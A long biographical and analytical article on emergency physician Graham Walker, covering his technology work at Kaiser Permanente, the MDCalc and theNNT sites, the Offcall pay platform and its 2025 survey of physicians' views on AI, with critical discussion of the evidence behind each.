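# Graham Walker: emergency physician, co-founder of MDCalc and Offcall, and writer on medical AI

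## Who is Graham Walker, and what did the job at Kaiser Permanente involve?

Graham Walker is an emergency physician and self-taught programmer in San Francisco. As a medical student he built MDCalc, a website of medical calculators for use at the bedside, and he later co-founded Offcall, a career and pay platform for doctors. For most of the time in between, he worked at The Permanente Medical Group (TPMG), the physician group that provides care to Kaiser Permanente members in Northern California. Kaiser Permanente is a non-profit system that insures and treats its members. Walker joined TPMG to see emergency patients and eventually spent about half his working time on AI and other technology.

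- 1998–2002: degree in social policy, Northwestern University
- 2003–2008: Stanford University School of Medicine (MDCalc dates from 2005)
- 2008–2011: residency in emergency medicine, St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital, Manhattan
- 2011–2012: fellowship in medical simulation, Stanford
- August 2012: joins TPMG as an emergency physician
- December 2017–May 2024: assistant physician in chief for technology
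- April 2024: co-director of Advanced Development at TPMG; co-founds Offcall a month later
- By July 2026: Head of AI at MDCalc, no longer at TPMG

Most of the months in this list come from *Graham Walker, MD*, a copy of Walker's career profile on the recruiting site Stackforce, so they are Walker's account rather than an employer's record. Doximity, a directory of physicians, lists the same years for medical school and residency. It also lists board certification in emergency medicine and in clinical informatics, the specialty concerned with how information systems are designed and used in patient care.

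### From health policy to the emergency department

Before going into medicine, Walker worked in Chicago around 2002 for Quentin Young, a physician and activist, on single-payer health insurance, under which one public body pays for everyone's care. The writer Kimberly Soenen worked on the same cause and interviewed Walker two decades later. Soenen (2025) reports in *The Emergency Department is the canary for the rest of the healthcare* that by then he was no longer sure single payer was the fix, because countries that have it are struggling too. He had chosen medicine over technology and policy because he could keep the other two as hobbies.

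Programming was a hobby for Walker. He taught himself to build web pages in high school and college, and before medical school he made sites for small businesses. One client, a roofer, kept calling to say the site was down when it was not. Walker finally went to the man's house and watched him type the web address into Google's search box. Google had no record of the site. Walker told Joseph the story on *Designing for Health*, a podcast on health care design, as a lesson in going to look before getting annoyed. He took much the same approach in his later work at Kaiser.

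Walker was chief resident in his final year at St. Luke's-Roosevelt. He then did a teaching fellowship at Stanford, where he trained students and residents on simulation mannequins and supervised their care of patients in the emergency department.

Emergency physicians see patients nobody has sorted yet, so they have to judge quickly who is in danger, which tests to run, and whether to admit someone, send them home or arrange a specialist. They often have to act before they are sure of the diagnosis, and Walker told Soenen that a good emergency doctor has to be comfortable with that. They also can't control how many people arrive. A 1986 federal law, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, guarantees access to emergency care whether or not the patient can pay. It doesn't require specialists to provide follow-up care, so an uninsured patient with a broken leg may leave with a splint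 and have no specialist to check the leg a week later.

The change Walker had noticed most over eight years was "boarding", in which patients wait in the emergency department because the hospital has no bed for them. He traced it to a shortage of places in nursing facilities, which keeps recovering patients in hospital beds that new patients need. Other patients are stuck because they are too ill to go home but don't meet insurers' criteria for admission. On some shifts, he said, more than a third of the patients in the department might be over 90.

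Doctors working like this use clinical decision support, which is any tool that gives a clinician information or advice about a specific patient when a decision has to be made. A simple form is the risk score, or clinical decision rule, a short published formula or checklist that turns a few findings about a patient into a probability or a recommendation. The Canadian CT Head Rule, for example, helps a doctor decide whether someone with a head injury can safely skip a scan. Walker describes the scores on MDCalc as evidence-based. The term comes from evidence-based medicine, which bases care on research graded by its strength, with randomised trials ranked above case series.

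### The technology jobs at TPMG

Walker first worked at TPMG, which has about 10,000 doctors, as an emergency physician at Kaiser's San Francisco hospital. The technology work began in earnest when Walker became assistant physician in chief, a role that covered that medical center and about 600 physicians. Walker handled training, outages and bug reports, and warned doctors about changes to the electronic health record, the software that stores patients' charts and that clinicians use to place orders. Kaiser's is a version of Epic, a widely used commercial system.

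His favourite project from those years was what he called IT rounds. About half a dozen people, including Walker, an Epic trainer and someone able to change the system's settings, would visit a department and ask what was annoying. They were looking for problems too small for anyone to report. In one clinic they noticed that a medical assistant who gave vaccinations kept clicking a button and then leaving for half a minute. She was fetching a handout from a printer across the hall, 10 or 20 times a day, because nobody had told her that her computer could use the printer right beside her.

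Walker had less success announcing big changes. Before Epic redesigned its main screen, he sent emails, recorded videos and asked the hospital's chief executive to show a slide about it. Three doctors still wrote to him in capitals to complain that no one had warned them. He told Joseph that he came to treat such emails as a normal part of any change rather than as a failure.

He also sat on the regional group that decides how the health record should work for emergency and urgent care. A new set of standard orders has to suit the surgeon and the pharmacist as well as the emergency doctor. Stanford AIMI's *BMIR Colloquium*, a notice for a January 2025 talk, describes him as leading emergency and urgent care strategy for the record. On 6 May 2024, Kaiser's podcast PermanenteDocs Chat introduced him in *Pushing the boundaries of medicine with technology and AI* (2024) as assistant physician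 in chief and clinical informatics lead. Seven weeks later, Outcomes Rocket's *Advancing Clinical Workflows With Responsible Healthcare AI with Dr. Graham Walker* (2024) gave his new title, co-director of Advanced Development. The timing of the change fits the dates in Walker's profile.

Walker's new job covered the whole medical group. According to the fullest description, in the Mind Full Medic Podcast's *The Art and Science of Bringing Joy and Humanity back to Medicine*, he worked on AI development, commercialization and partnerships under TPMG's Chief Innovation Officer. His profile also lists pilots and trial versions of new tools. In January 2025, on *AI vs. Doctors*, an episode of emergency physician Mel Herbert's podcast Dirty White Coat, Walker said he spent about half his week on clinical work and half on AI and technology.

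### Predictive models: where to set the alarm

Walker divides medical AI into predictive and generative AI. Predictive models use recorded data to estimate the chance of an event, such as a patient's deterioration. Generative AI produces text or other content, and includes the large language models behind chatbots and medical answer tools. The notes to *How to Build AI Tools That Doctors Actually Use*, from Building With AI, another podcast he appeared on, include hospital examples of each type, with models that detect deterioration and AI scribes that take over paperwork. Kaiser has used both on a large scale and published results for each.

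A predictive model estimates the probability that a patient will get worse, and someone has to choose how high that probability must be before a nurse gets a call. Lowering the threshold catches more of the patients who are about to get worse, but it also causes more false alarms, and staff who hear too many start to ignore them.

Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor scores hospital patients every hour using laboratory results, vital signs, existing illnesses and other data. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that issues an alert when a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. At that threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 49%, so it catches about half the patients who deteriorate. It produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. If the model's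 estimates are accurate, a patient who just reaches the threshold has a 92% chance of not deteriorating in the next 12 hours, so a large share of alerts will be false alarms. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the patients the model now misses, but it would also produce more alerts about stable patients.

Other hospitals have made different trade-offs between precision and recall. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a model at Stanford Hospital that scores patients from 0 to 100 and alerts at 65. At that cutoff, precision and recall were both 20% in Stanford's validation data, meaning that one in five flagged patients deteriorated and the model flagged one in five of all patients who deteriorated. The two hospitals predicted different events over different time windows, so the figures do not show which model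 is better.

Kaiser dealt with the false alarms by having specially trained nurses screen the alerts off site. Ward staff never see the raw alerts. The off-site nurses read the patient's chart first and contact the hospital's rapid-response nurse only if they are worried. The rapid-response nurse then assesses the patient and calls the physician.

Escobar and colleagues tested the whole arrangement as it spread through 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient would have set off an alert had the system been running. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020), 15.8% of the first group died within 30 days, against 20.4% of the second, a relative drop of about 23%. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, trends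 over time and other differences, the drop was 16% (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%).

This was a large study with a careful analysis, but it was not a randomised trial. Most hospitals joined in an order set by practical considerations, and the comparison group included patients from the year before the rollout began, so other improvements in care could account for some of the gain. The result also reflects the combined effect of the model and the nurses. Stronger evidence for early warning systems in general has come from outside Kaiser. In a trial summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, which randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, in-hospital mortality was 0.55% with an early warning system and 0.95% without. That system used nurses' notes, though, and earlier ones based on vital signs and laboratory values had mixed results.

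### AI scribes: why they spread fast

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor checks and edits. *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, reports that 7,260 TPMG physicians used AI scribes in 2,576,627 patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024.

Doctors adopted the scribe faster than one might expect, partly because it was easy to learn. Kristine Lee, the TPMG physician who oversees virtual medicine and technology, said in AMA's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* that there was no need to teach 10,000 physicians a complicated routine. TPMG offered a one-hour webinar and on-site trainers, and had insisted on notes that needed little editing. The scribe also took away a chore doctors disliked, and uptake was highest in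 the departments with the most documentation and burnout, including emergency medicine. The stakes were lower because the software makes no recommendations about care. Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction* adds that a doctor's age made no difference to adoption.

The scribes save time, but less than the total suggests. AMA's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* (2025) gives that total as 15,791 hours, or about 22 seconds for each of 2.58 million encounters. Even if every saved hour had gone to the 3,447 physicians who used the scribe at least 100 times, they would have gained less than five hours each over the whole period, which is hard to reconcile with saving an hour a day. The top third of users accounted for 89% of all use. Frequent users saved two and a half times as much time per note as the others, but they had chosen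 to use the scribe heavily and had spent more time on notes to begin with.

Doctors may value the scribe for something other than the time it saves. In TPMG's survey, 88% of doctors said it had a positive effect on their visits, and 47% of patients thought their doctor looked at the screen less, though only 102 doctors and 118 patients answered. To check accuracy in the pilot, reviewers scored 35 AI-generated transcripts, which averaged 48 out of 50 and had few hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a generative AI system presents as fact). That sample is too small to reveal much about rare but dangerous errors across millions of visits.

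Walker's biographies say he helped lead the deployment of technology and AI at TPMG, but he was not an author of either Kaiser evaluation, and no public source credits him with building the alert system or choosing the scribe. He told Herbert that he wanted scribes to prepare orders next. He would tell a patient that he suspected appendicitis and planned blood tests and a CT scan, then return to his desk to find the orders waiting for his signature. He considered this low-risk because the doctor would still approve each order. Herbert worried that for-profit hospitals would use the time saved to cut staff and give each doctor more patients. Walker shared this worry, but thought physician-owned TPMG mainly wanted to keep its doctors from burning out and leaving.

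### What Walker leaves to human judgment

In August 2025 Walker wrote a LinkedIn post about the part of a medical decision that he thinks still belongs to people. *Human Judgment Still Most Reliable In Complex Medical Decision-Making* (Gamble, 2025) summarises his point that an emergency doctor faces a mass of information in which one small detail may lead to the crucial diagnosis. Walker thinks AI can help process the data but falls short in judging what they mean for a particular patient.

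He had given Herbert a more concrete example in January. Doctors are nearly always right about a sprained ankle, but software might still suggest an infected joint, an idea Walker called "kind of crazy" for such a patient. A clinician who could not tell the two apart might then put a needle into the ankle and order more tests, when the patient needed a painkiller and a bandage. As with alert thresholds, a tool designed to miss nothing will generate work, cost and some harm among the many people who are fine. Walker preferred AI to act like an eager intern who raises every possibility, with an experienced doctor deciding which to drop.

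He also pointed out that in most comparisons of AI with doctors, somebody has already questioned the patient and written up the case. The study he and Herbert were discussing had found GPT-4 worse than average Swedish family doctors on open-ended cases. Walker noted at the time that the model was already out of date, and its score is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. His objection about who questions the patient does not depend on the score, but it would weaken if software learned to do the questioning well.

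### Leaving TPMG

Walker left TPMG by July 2026, but the exact date is not public. A May 2026 copy of his profile still lists the TPMG posts as current. If it was up to date, he left in early summer, but people are often slow to update such profiles. His speaker biography for an industry conference that July, Fierce Pharma Week's *Graham Walker, MD*, describes his TPMG work in the past tense and names him Head of AI at MDCalc. In November MDCalc referred to a Kaiser doctor as his "former TPMG colleague".

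The "nearly two decades" at TPMG in the same conference biography cannot be right, because he finished his residency in New York in 2011 and joined TPMG in August 2012, which makes just under 14 years. Counting from his medical degree in 2008 would give 18, so the phrase may describe his whole career as a doctor. The biography still calls him an emergency physician, but the only practice it mentions is his work at Kaiser, and whether he sees patients anywhere now is not public.

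## How was MDCalc built, and how far can its calculators be trusted?

Walker started MDCalc in 2005, as a medical student at Stanford, so that he wouldn't have to memorise risk scores. The alternative was searching through pocket cards, PDFs and textbooks during a shift, so he built a basic website to calculate them. In *A Letter From the Founders*, Walker and Habboushe (2025) call it "a coping mechanism" rather than a company. They write that doctors do have to memorise some things, such as drug doses for a cardiac arrest, but that nobody designed risk scores as a test of memory.

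Joe Habboushe, the emergency physician who is now MDCalc's chief executive, joined after he and Walker met in residency. Walker began residency in 2008, so the site was about three years old by then. Company accounts tend to omit the years before Habboushe joined. According to an MDCalc recruiting page, two "practicing emergency physicians" founded the site in 2005, when Walker was three years away from his medical degree. Even the founders' own letter describes "two trainees" at the founding.

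Both men worked full time in emergency departments while they added scores one by one, and they took no outside funding, according to the notes to Offcall's *How Two ER Doctors Created the Top Clinical Tool for Physicians* (2025), an episode of Walker's own podcast. By MDCalc's count, reported in Emergency Physicians Monthly's *The Smartphone Doctor Has Arrived*, its library grew from 80 scores to more than 360 in four years. An iPhone app came out in 2016, followed by an Android version in April 2017, according to MDCalc. In December 2025 the founders counted nearly 900 calculators, while the company said more than 800 in a press release that month.

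MDCalc is free to use, and its *Frequently Asked Questions*, written when the site was 14 years old, says the two founders still owned and ran it with "no outside money or influence". According to *Mission Before Monetisation* (2026), from the AI company Heidi, the founders discussed advertising, connections to electronic health records and continuing medical education as business models on the company's podcast. They also discussed the ethics of making money from doctors' attention.

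### Who writes the pages, and who uses them

Doctors write the text around each calculator. MDCalc's editorial board advises on content and recruits contributors in each specialty, and the founders say their own clinicians review every tool by hand. iMedicalApps (2016) reviewed the new iPhone app and found short summaries of the main studies, links to the papers, "pearls" and pitfalls, next steps, and commentary from the scores' creators. The reviewer thought one rival app was prettier and noted that another had more calculators, but neither had nearly as much evidence. A score's creators probably know its weak points better than anyone else, but they also have a reason to want people to use it.

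Most of the figures for MDCalc's reach come from the company:

| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15% of US physicians each month | MDCalc |
| 2017 | 65% of US attending physicians and 79% of residents, regularly | Survey |
| Undated | More than 65% of US physicians each month | MDCalc |
| December 2025 | More than four in five US clinicians | MDCalc's founders |
| June 2026 | 85% of US clinicians | Heidi's notes to its interview with the founders |

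The 2017 survey may be the one run by EB Medicine, a publisher of evidence reviews. Emergency Physicians Monthly reports that it included 348 attendings (doctors who have finished their training) from several specialties.

These numbers don't form a single trend, because some count physicians and others count "clinicians". MDCalc goes further on a help page, claiming that more than 80% of US "healthcare professionals" use it. That is hard to reconcile with the press release's figure of 1.3 million US clinicians, since the country has more than four million registered nurses alone. The 80% is more plausible if it covers only doctors and others who diagnose and prescribe. In the same release, MDCalc (2025) calls itself the second most widely used clinical reference, citing a survey by the non-profit Health Tech Without Borders. The evidence supports wide use but not an exact share, and popularity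 doesn't show that a given calculator is right.

### What a score of 92 means

The founders' letter tells of a critical care doctor in Australia who had two very sick patients and one intensive care bed. One patient, a man with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs), had some borderline vital signs but had been stable for several hours. The other, a mother with sepsis, was starting to deteriorate. The doctor used MDCalc to calculate the man's Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index (PESI), felt confident that he could go to an ordinary ward, and gave the bed to the mother.

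PESI estimates the chance that a patient with a pulmonary embolism will die within 30 days. Aujesky, Obrosky and colleagues built it from the records of 15,531 patients discharged from 186 Pennsylvania hospitals (*Derivation and Validation of a Prognostic Model for Pulmonary Embolism*, 2005). They used two-thirds of the records to find which facts available on arrival were independently linked to death, and gave more points to the stronger predictors. They then checked the score on the remaining third and on 221 patients in Switzerland and France.

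To calculate it, a doctor starts with the patient's age in years. Male sex, heart failure and chronic lung disease add 10 points each. A pulse of at least 110, a breathing rate of at least 30, a temperature below 36°C and an oxygen saturation below 90% add 20 each. Cancer adds 30, as does a systolic blood pressure below 100, and confusion or another altered mental state adds 60. The total puts the patient in one of five classes:

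| Class | Score | 30-day deaths, original sample | 30-day deaths, remaining third | 30-day deaths, European sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 65 or less | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0% |
| II | 66–85 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| III | 86–105 | 6.5% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| IV | 106–125 | 10.4% | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| V | Over 125 | 24.5% | 23.9% | 10.0% |

MDCalc's *Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index (PESI)* uses the same 11 inputs and cut-offs as the published score. For example, a hypothetical 62-year-old man with a pulse of 112 and none of the other findings would score 92 (62 for age, 10 for sex and 20 for pulse), which is class III. In the original sample, 6.5% of patients in that class died within 30 days. The European figure is about half that, but it is based on two deaths among about 62 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 11.2%. The European study also excluded the most severely ill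 patients.

If the man's pulse were 108 instead, he would score 72 and fall into class II, where 3.1% died. A difference of four beats a minute can't halve anyone's risk of death. The estimate changes that much because the score reduces pulse to a yes-or-no question and then sorts the totals into bands.

PESI also uses no scan or blood test to check the heart, even though a large clot can kill by overloading the heart's right side. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome* (Craciun, Avram and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2026 American guideline adds these checks. A patient with symptoms and a PESI above 85 goes into category C. Doctors then check the right ventricle and blood markers of strain, and assign C1 if both are normal, C2 if one is abnormal and C3 if both are. Signs that the circulation is starting to fail move the patient up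 to category D. The man with 92 points could belong in any of these groups.

MDCalc's page warns that PESI predicts poorly in intermediate-risk groups and that heart function may change the assessment. But its management advice describes everyone above 85 as at high overall risk and suggests considering intensive care for those with higher scores, which gives doctors little help with a patient who scores 92. An older copy of the page also told doctors not to overlook other worrying findings because of a low score. Aujesky and colleagues give the example of an otherwise healthy 40-year-old woman with dangerously low oxygen. She would get 40 points for age and 20 for low oxygen, and her total of 60 would put her in the lowest risk class, though few doctors would send her home.

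PESI is best supported in classes I and II, where MDCalc cites a trial that found home treatment no worse than hospital treatment. The Australian doctor wanted to know whether a man might collapse in the next few hours without intensive care, and a 30-day death rate is only indirect evidence about that. Walker and Habboushe's story is good evidence that doctors rely on MDCalc under pressure, but weak evidence that the decision was sound, because they give neither the man's score nor his outcome.

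### TheNNT: does the treatment help?

A doctor can use PESI to estimate how much danger a patient is in, but not how much a treatment would help. Walker's second website, theNNT, dealt with treatments. *Introducing Medicine by the Numbers*, an announcement in the journal American Family Physician, credits David Newman and Walker with developing the site in 2010.

 

Newman was also an emergency physician. Today's Hospitalist's *Taking a critical look at the evidence* (2010) counts five emergency physicians among TheNNT.com's creators and quotes Walker, then a chief resident, on how little time they had to look up research. Zehtabchi (2019), the site's editor-in-chief, writes in *TheNNT.com* that Walker designed the graphics and interface while the others produced and edited the content. The site covered about 200 illnesses by 2014 (PBS NewsHour, 2014), and it now belongs to MDCalc's parent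 company, MD Aware.

The name stands for "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one more of them to benefit. TheNNT calculates it by dividing 100 by the absolute risk reduction, which is the percentage-point difference in outcome rates between the untreated and treated groups. *Aspirin Given Immediately for a Major Heart Attack (STEMI)* (Quaas, 2009) applies this to a trial of more than 17,000 people. Within a month, 11.8% of those given a placebo had died, against 9.4% of those given aspirin. The difference before rounding is 2.37 points, so doctors have to treat about 42 patients to save one life. Aspirin causes minor bleeding in about one patient in 167.

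An advertiser could truthfully describe the same trial's result as a 20% cut in deaths without mentioning that most patients would have lived or died regardless. The NNT also leaves out information, such as the starting rate. Zehtabchi points out that a treatment has an NNT of 20 whether it raises the rate of a good outcome from 5% to 10% or from 90% to 95%, though patients might feel very differently about the two. The number also varies with how ill the patients were to begin with.

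TheNNT also gives each treatment a colour, from green (benefits outweigh harms) to black (harms clearly outweigh benefits). MDCalc announced a comparable grade for its calculators only in December 2025.

### Morgenstern's case against decision rules

Justin Morgenstern, an emergency physician who writes the blog First10EM, argues that many calculators have not earned doctors' trust. In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, Morgenstern (2023) describes using a score called RASP to assess HIV risk after needlestick injuries. When he looked for the research behind it, he found only a 2003 paper that explained how to use the score but not where it came from. Yet MDCalc displayed the result as a specific number, with no confidence interval to show it might be wrong.

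More broadly, he complains that researchers seldom test a rule against the judgment of the doctor who would otherwise make the decision. He cites a review of one leading emergency medicine journal in which only 15 of 131 studies of decision aids made that comparison. The aid beat doctors' judgment in two of the comparisons. ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation*, which covers the same review, counts 21 publications with a comparison and six in which the aid clearly did worse. In most of the rest, neither was clearly better.

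Even an accurate rule may not improve care. When researchers introduced the Canadian CT Head Rule at six emergency departments, the share of patients scanned rose from 63% to 76%. At six comparison departments, it rose from 68% to 74%. The rule failed to reduce scanning. Morgenstern suspects that it caused extra scans, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Morgenstern thinks convenience makes matters worse. Opening MDCalc takes almost no effort, unlike ordering a blood test, so doctors apply rules to patients whom the original researchers would never have included in their studies. Colleagues have told him to discharge patients with low PESI scores when he could see other reasons to keep them in hospital.

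Morgenstern's evidence supports caution more than it supports the claim in his title. ACEP Now warns against assuming that untested aids are as poor as the tested ones, and says some of the ties may reflect badly designed comparisons. Morgenstern grants that a rule that only matches an experienced doctor's judgment might still help a novice, or the same doctor at four in the morning, but there is no proof that it does. He would keep a handful of rules backed by controlled trials, including the Ottawa ankle rule, though he notes that a later study found it made no difference to the number of X-rays.

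Morgenstern has since hardened his position on at least one rule. In 2023 he was willing to use PECARN, a rule for children's head injuries, to reverse his own decision to order a scan. Morgenstern (2026), in *3 foot falls and other arbitrary cutoffs we use (Oishi 2026)*, tells doctors not to use it at all. He also attacks hard cut-offs, giving the example of a diner whose chest pain starts at a 50th birthday dinner. The diner passes a clot rule that evening but fails it the next morning. A hard cut-off creates the same problem for the man with a pulse of 112.

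### How MDCalc plans to grade its calculators

MDCalc's Quality Rating System will give each tool an overall score and show beneath it the scores for three components, according to the December 2025 announcement. "Importance" covers clinical need and agreement with professional societies' guidance. "Scientific soundness" covers how researchers developed the tool, how well it performs, and whether it is biased. This component draws on PROBAST, a standard checklist for finding flaws in studies of prediction models. "Usability and feasibility" covers whether a clinician at the bedside would have the information the tool needs. A model that has worsened disparities between groups of patients in real-world studies gets no points for fairness.

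Shazia Siddique, a physician who advises MDCalc, led the development. The team used a modified Delphi process, in which experts give their opinions over several rounds until they reach consensus. MDCalc promised the ratings for early 2026. In May, it still said in *Grading the Calculators* that they would launch "soon", and it listed four components, with fairness now separate from scientific soundness. MDCalc has since added a question-and-answer page, *Quality Rating System*, to its main site, where it promises further refinement.

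The company attributes the project to the growing number of clinical models and to work with the Council of Medical Specialty Societies on fairness in algorithms, not to Morgenstern's criticism. Still, the project answers part of that criticism. A score with no known derivation, like RASP, should get a low grade for scientific soundness, and doctors would see that without looking for a 2003 paper. A low grade would also show that the result is less precise than it looks, though it is no substitute for a confidence interval around the patient's own number.

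The published criteria don't mention a comparison with doctors' judgment, which is the test Morgenstern cares about most. They also don't require a trial showing that patients do better when doctors use the tool. He thinks guidelines should not recommend rules that lack such trials, but the criteria could reward those rules for agreeing with guidelines. A popular, convenient tool could then earn a respectable overall grade without anyone having shown that it improves care. Doctors would have to open the component scores to see the reasons for the grade, which would come from MDCalc, a company that benefits when they use its calculators.

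## What is Offcall, and what did its survey find about doctors and AI?

Offcall, which Walker co-founded in 2024, gives doctors figures about their own jobs. Employed doctors rarely know what their colleagues earn, so they have no good way to judge a contract offer, while the employer knows what it pays everyone. *How Doctors Really Feel About AI* (2025), an issue of Offcall's newsletter, argues that hospitals and staffing firms use this knowledge to doctors' disadvantage.

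Salary surveys existed before Offcall, but its chief executive, Jake Horowitz, says they were hard for doctors to access and mostly served employers, in the KevinMD podcast interview *New data reveals the massive pay gap for women ER doctors* (2025). In another issue of Offcall's newsletter, *What Do Physicians Really Think About AI?* (2025), the employment lawyer Michael Johnson complains that many large hospital systems tell doctors their pay is at the "50th percentile" without showing them what that means or whether the figures are right.

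### How the pay platform works

Doctors join Offcall for free and anonymously enter their pay and workload, and the company pools the entries so that doctors can compare jobs. According to FinSMEs' *Offcall Raises $2M in Funding* (2024), the data include patient volume, call schedules, benefits and administrative culture. These details matter because a higher salary may just reflect more patients or more nights on call. The launch announcement described the database as "verified" but did not explain how the company checks anonymous salary entries.

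In a pitch quoted by Chowdhry (2024) in *Offcall*, Walker said that doctors would never treat a patient without knowing the vital signs, yet they choose jobs without "financial vital signs". He has also used the platform to help with a particular negotiation, asking anesthesiologists in one newsletter to add their pay anonymously and send negotiating tips for a group of colleagues.

The company launched publicly in December 2024 with $2 million in seed funding, Axios (2024) reported. The investors were Bloomberg Beta, Roar Ventures and 26 physicians, including Habboushe, Walker's partner at MDCalc, and Shiv Rao, founder and chief executive of Abridge, which sells an AI scribe. Horowitz, who is not a doctor, runs Offcall.

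### The pay gap in emergency medicine

Offcall's best-known pay finding is about Walker's own specialty. Walker, Lewiss and Horowitz (2025) report in *Why women ER doctors earn $21,000 less than men* that women emergency physicians earn about $21,000 a year less than men, after adjusting for hours, years in practice, patient volume, practice setting and cost of living. The gap was $28,000 in mid-career, and Offcall put it at $40,211 among doctors with at least 20 years in practice. It was widest, at $58,942, in jobs that tie pay to productivity.

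Many doctors had assumed emergency medicine was fairer than other specialties, because its doctors work set shifts and the bill is much the same whoever sees the patient. Horowitz told KevinMD that most of the sceptical messages he received came from men, who often said it didn't happen at their hospital.

The exact size of the gap is hard to check. Walker and colleagues describe the sample only as "thousands" of data points, several of which can come from one doctor, and they give no confidence interval. They open with two doctors at the same hospital, but the adjustments they list include the type of practice but not the individual hospital. The annual and hourly figures are also hard to reconcile. An hourly gap of $17 would come to $34,000 over the 2,000 hours a year in their example, while the annual gap of $21,000 would match about 1,235 hours. The two figures may come from different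 calculations, but Walker and colleagues don't say.

Other surveys have found a pay gap between men and women. *Association of gender and personal choices with salaries* found that among doctors who finished emergency medicine training in 2019, men's median starting salary was $30,000 higher than women's. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from about $7,000 to $53,000, because only 270 of the 2,192 doctors contacted gave a salary for a first job. About half the men called pay very important in choosing a job, compared with 30% of the women, so some of the gap may reflect the jobs they chose. The trade journal JUCM reports emergency medicine pay of $380,000 for women and $416,000 for men, based on figures from Merit Health, another pay platform.

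### The podcast, the referral tool and Walker's role

Walker hosts Offcall's weekly podcast, *How I Doctor*, which began in 2024. Play Podcasts listed 81 episodes by about May 2026, most a little over half an hour long. Guests have included Josh Green, the emergency physician who became governor of Hawaii, and doctors who run AI companies.

In 2026 Offcall expanded beyond pay, announcing a private test of a referral tool in Columbus, Ohio, with other cities to follow. A doctor can search for a specialist by procedure or location, send a referral with one tap instead of a fax, and track its status. Doctors can also message each other. According to its App Store listing, the Offcall app is free and open only to licensed clinicians, whom it verifies by their national provider number. Walker and Basil Kahwash, an allergist in Ohio, wrote an open letter on fixing referrals.

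The tool could save a doctor a lot of phone calls, but it can't make a specialist accept an uninsured patient.

Walker now has roles at both MDCalc and Offcall. As MDCalc's Head of AI, he works on clinical AI tools for physicians and health systems, according to Fierce Pharma Week. He hosted an episode of MDCalc's podcast in November 2026. He is also Offcall's main public voice.

### What doctors told Offcall about AI

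Offcall surveyed about 1,000 physicians in 106 specialties in October 2025 and published the results that December in its *2025 Physicians AI Report*. The fullest account is Fierce Healthcare's *Most doctors are deep into AI adoption but dissatisfied with employers' approach*. In the survey, 67% of physicians said they used AI every day in their practice, and only 3% never used it. While 84% said AI made them better at their jobs, 78% expected it to make patients healthier. Most (87%) did not expect to lose their jobs to AI within ten years, and 42% said it made them more likely to stay in medicine.

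The doctors were much less happy with their employers. Offcall reported that 81% were frustrated with how their organizations handled AI, and 71% said they had little or no influence over which tools they got. Only 10% felt they had real control, most of them in private practice. Nearly half rated their employer's communication about AI as poor.

One doctor quoted in the Today's Hospitalist article *Physicians like AI—but not the tech their practices are using* complained that "tools just appear in the EHR [electronic health record] one day". Others complained that their hospitals had been evaluating AI for years without introducing any. Walker said on Offcall's podcast that the first complaint reminded him of the arrival of electronic records. Federal money had pushed hospitals to buy systems that met regulators' criteria, and nobody had prioritized whether doctors and nurses liked using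 them.

When Offcall asked doctors to choose the two areas where they most needed AI, they gave these answers:

| Need | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Documentation and scribing | 65% |
| Administrative burdens | 48% |
| Clinical decision support | 43% |
| Extra capacity | 27% |
| Bringing data together | 20% |

Yet when Offcall asked which tool had made the biggest difference to their practice, 45% named OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions from published research. ChatGPT came second with 16%. The AI scribes Abridge and DAX Copilot had 5% and 2.4%. The gap may have more to do with who chooses the software than with quality. A doctor can open ChatGPT or OpenEvidence without asking anyone, and some respondents said they did, but a scribe that works with the health record usually needs the hospital's approval.

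The most common fear, at 30%, was that insurers or administrators would control AI and use it for their own ends. Walker's example was an insurer-run model that nudges doctors towards fewer admissions or tests. Liability came next, at 20%. Doctors worried that courts would blame them for following bad AI advice and that patients would sue them for not using AI. Loss of the art of medicine and unreliable technology followed at 15% each, and weaker human connection at 10%.

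### Who answered, and what they were asked

Offcall recruited respondents through an open web link. It asked every newsletter reader to take the survey and repost it, and promised a "thank you" prize to those who completed and shared it. Afterwards, the company thanked its subscribers and users for filling it in.

This probably brought in too many AI users. Offcall's newsletter regularly covers AI tools, and its readers include doctors who follow Walker because he writes about them. Doctors with no interest in AI were less likely to see the link and had less reason to click it. A random sample of 1,000 would usually have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that calculation doesn't apply to volunteers. The response rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many doctors saw the link. With 106 specialties, there were fewer than ten doctors in each on average, too few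 to compare most specialties.

Offcall's survey form, *What Doctors Really Feel About AI in Medicine* (2025), also favoured one answer. It asked doctors how much influence they had after an introduction stating that employers too often "imposed" AI tools on them and rarely consulted them. People who join a platform that criticises employers may also have been unhappy with their own already.

The 81% figure seems to come from a question about how doctors' employers were doing on the speed of AI adoption. Today's Hospitalist reports that 19% were happy with the speed, so the 81% seems to be everyone else who answered. None of the form's 25 questions asked whether doctors were frustrated with how their employer deployed AI. The figure is therefore good evidence that many respondents disliked the pace, but weaker evidence that they disliked the rest of the rollout.

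### How other surveys compare

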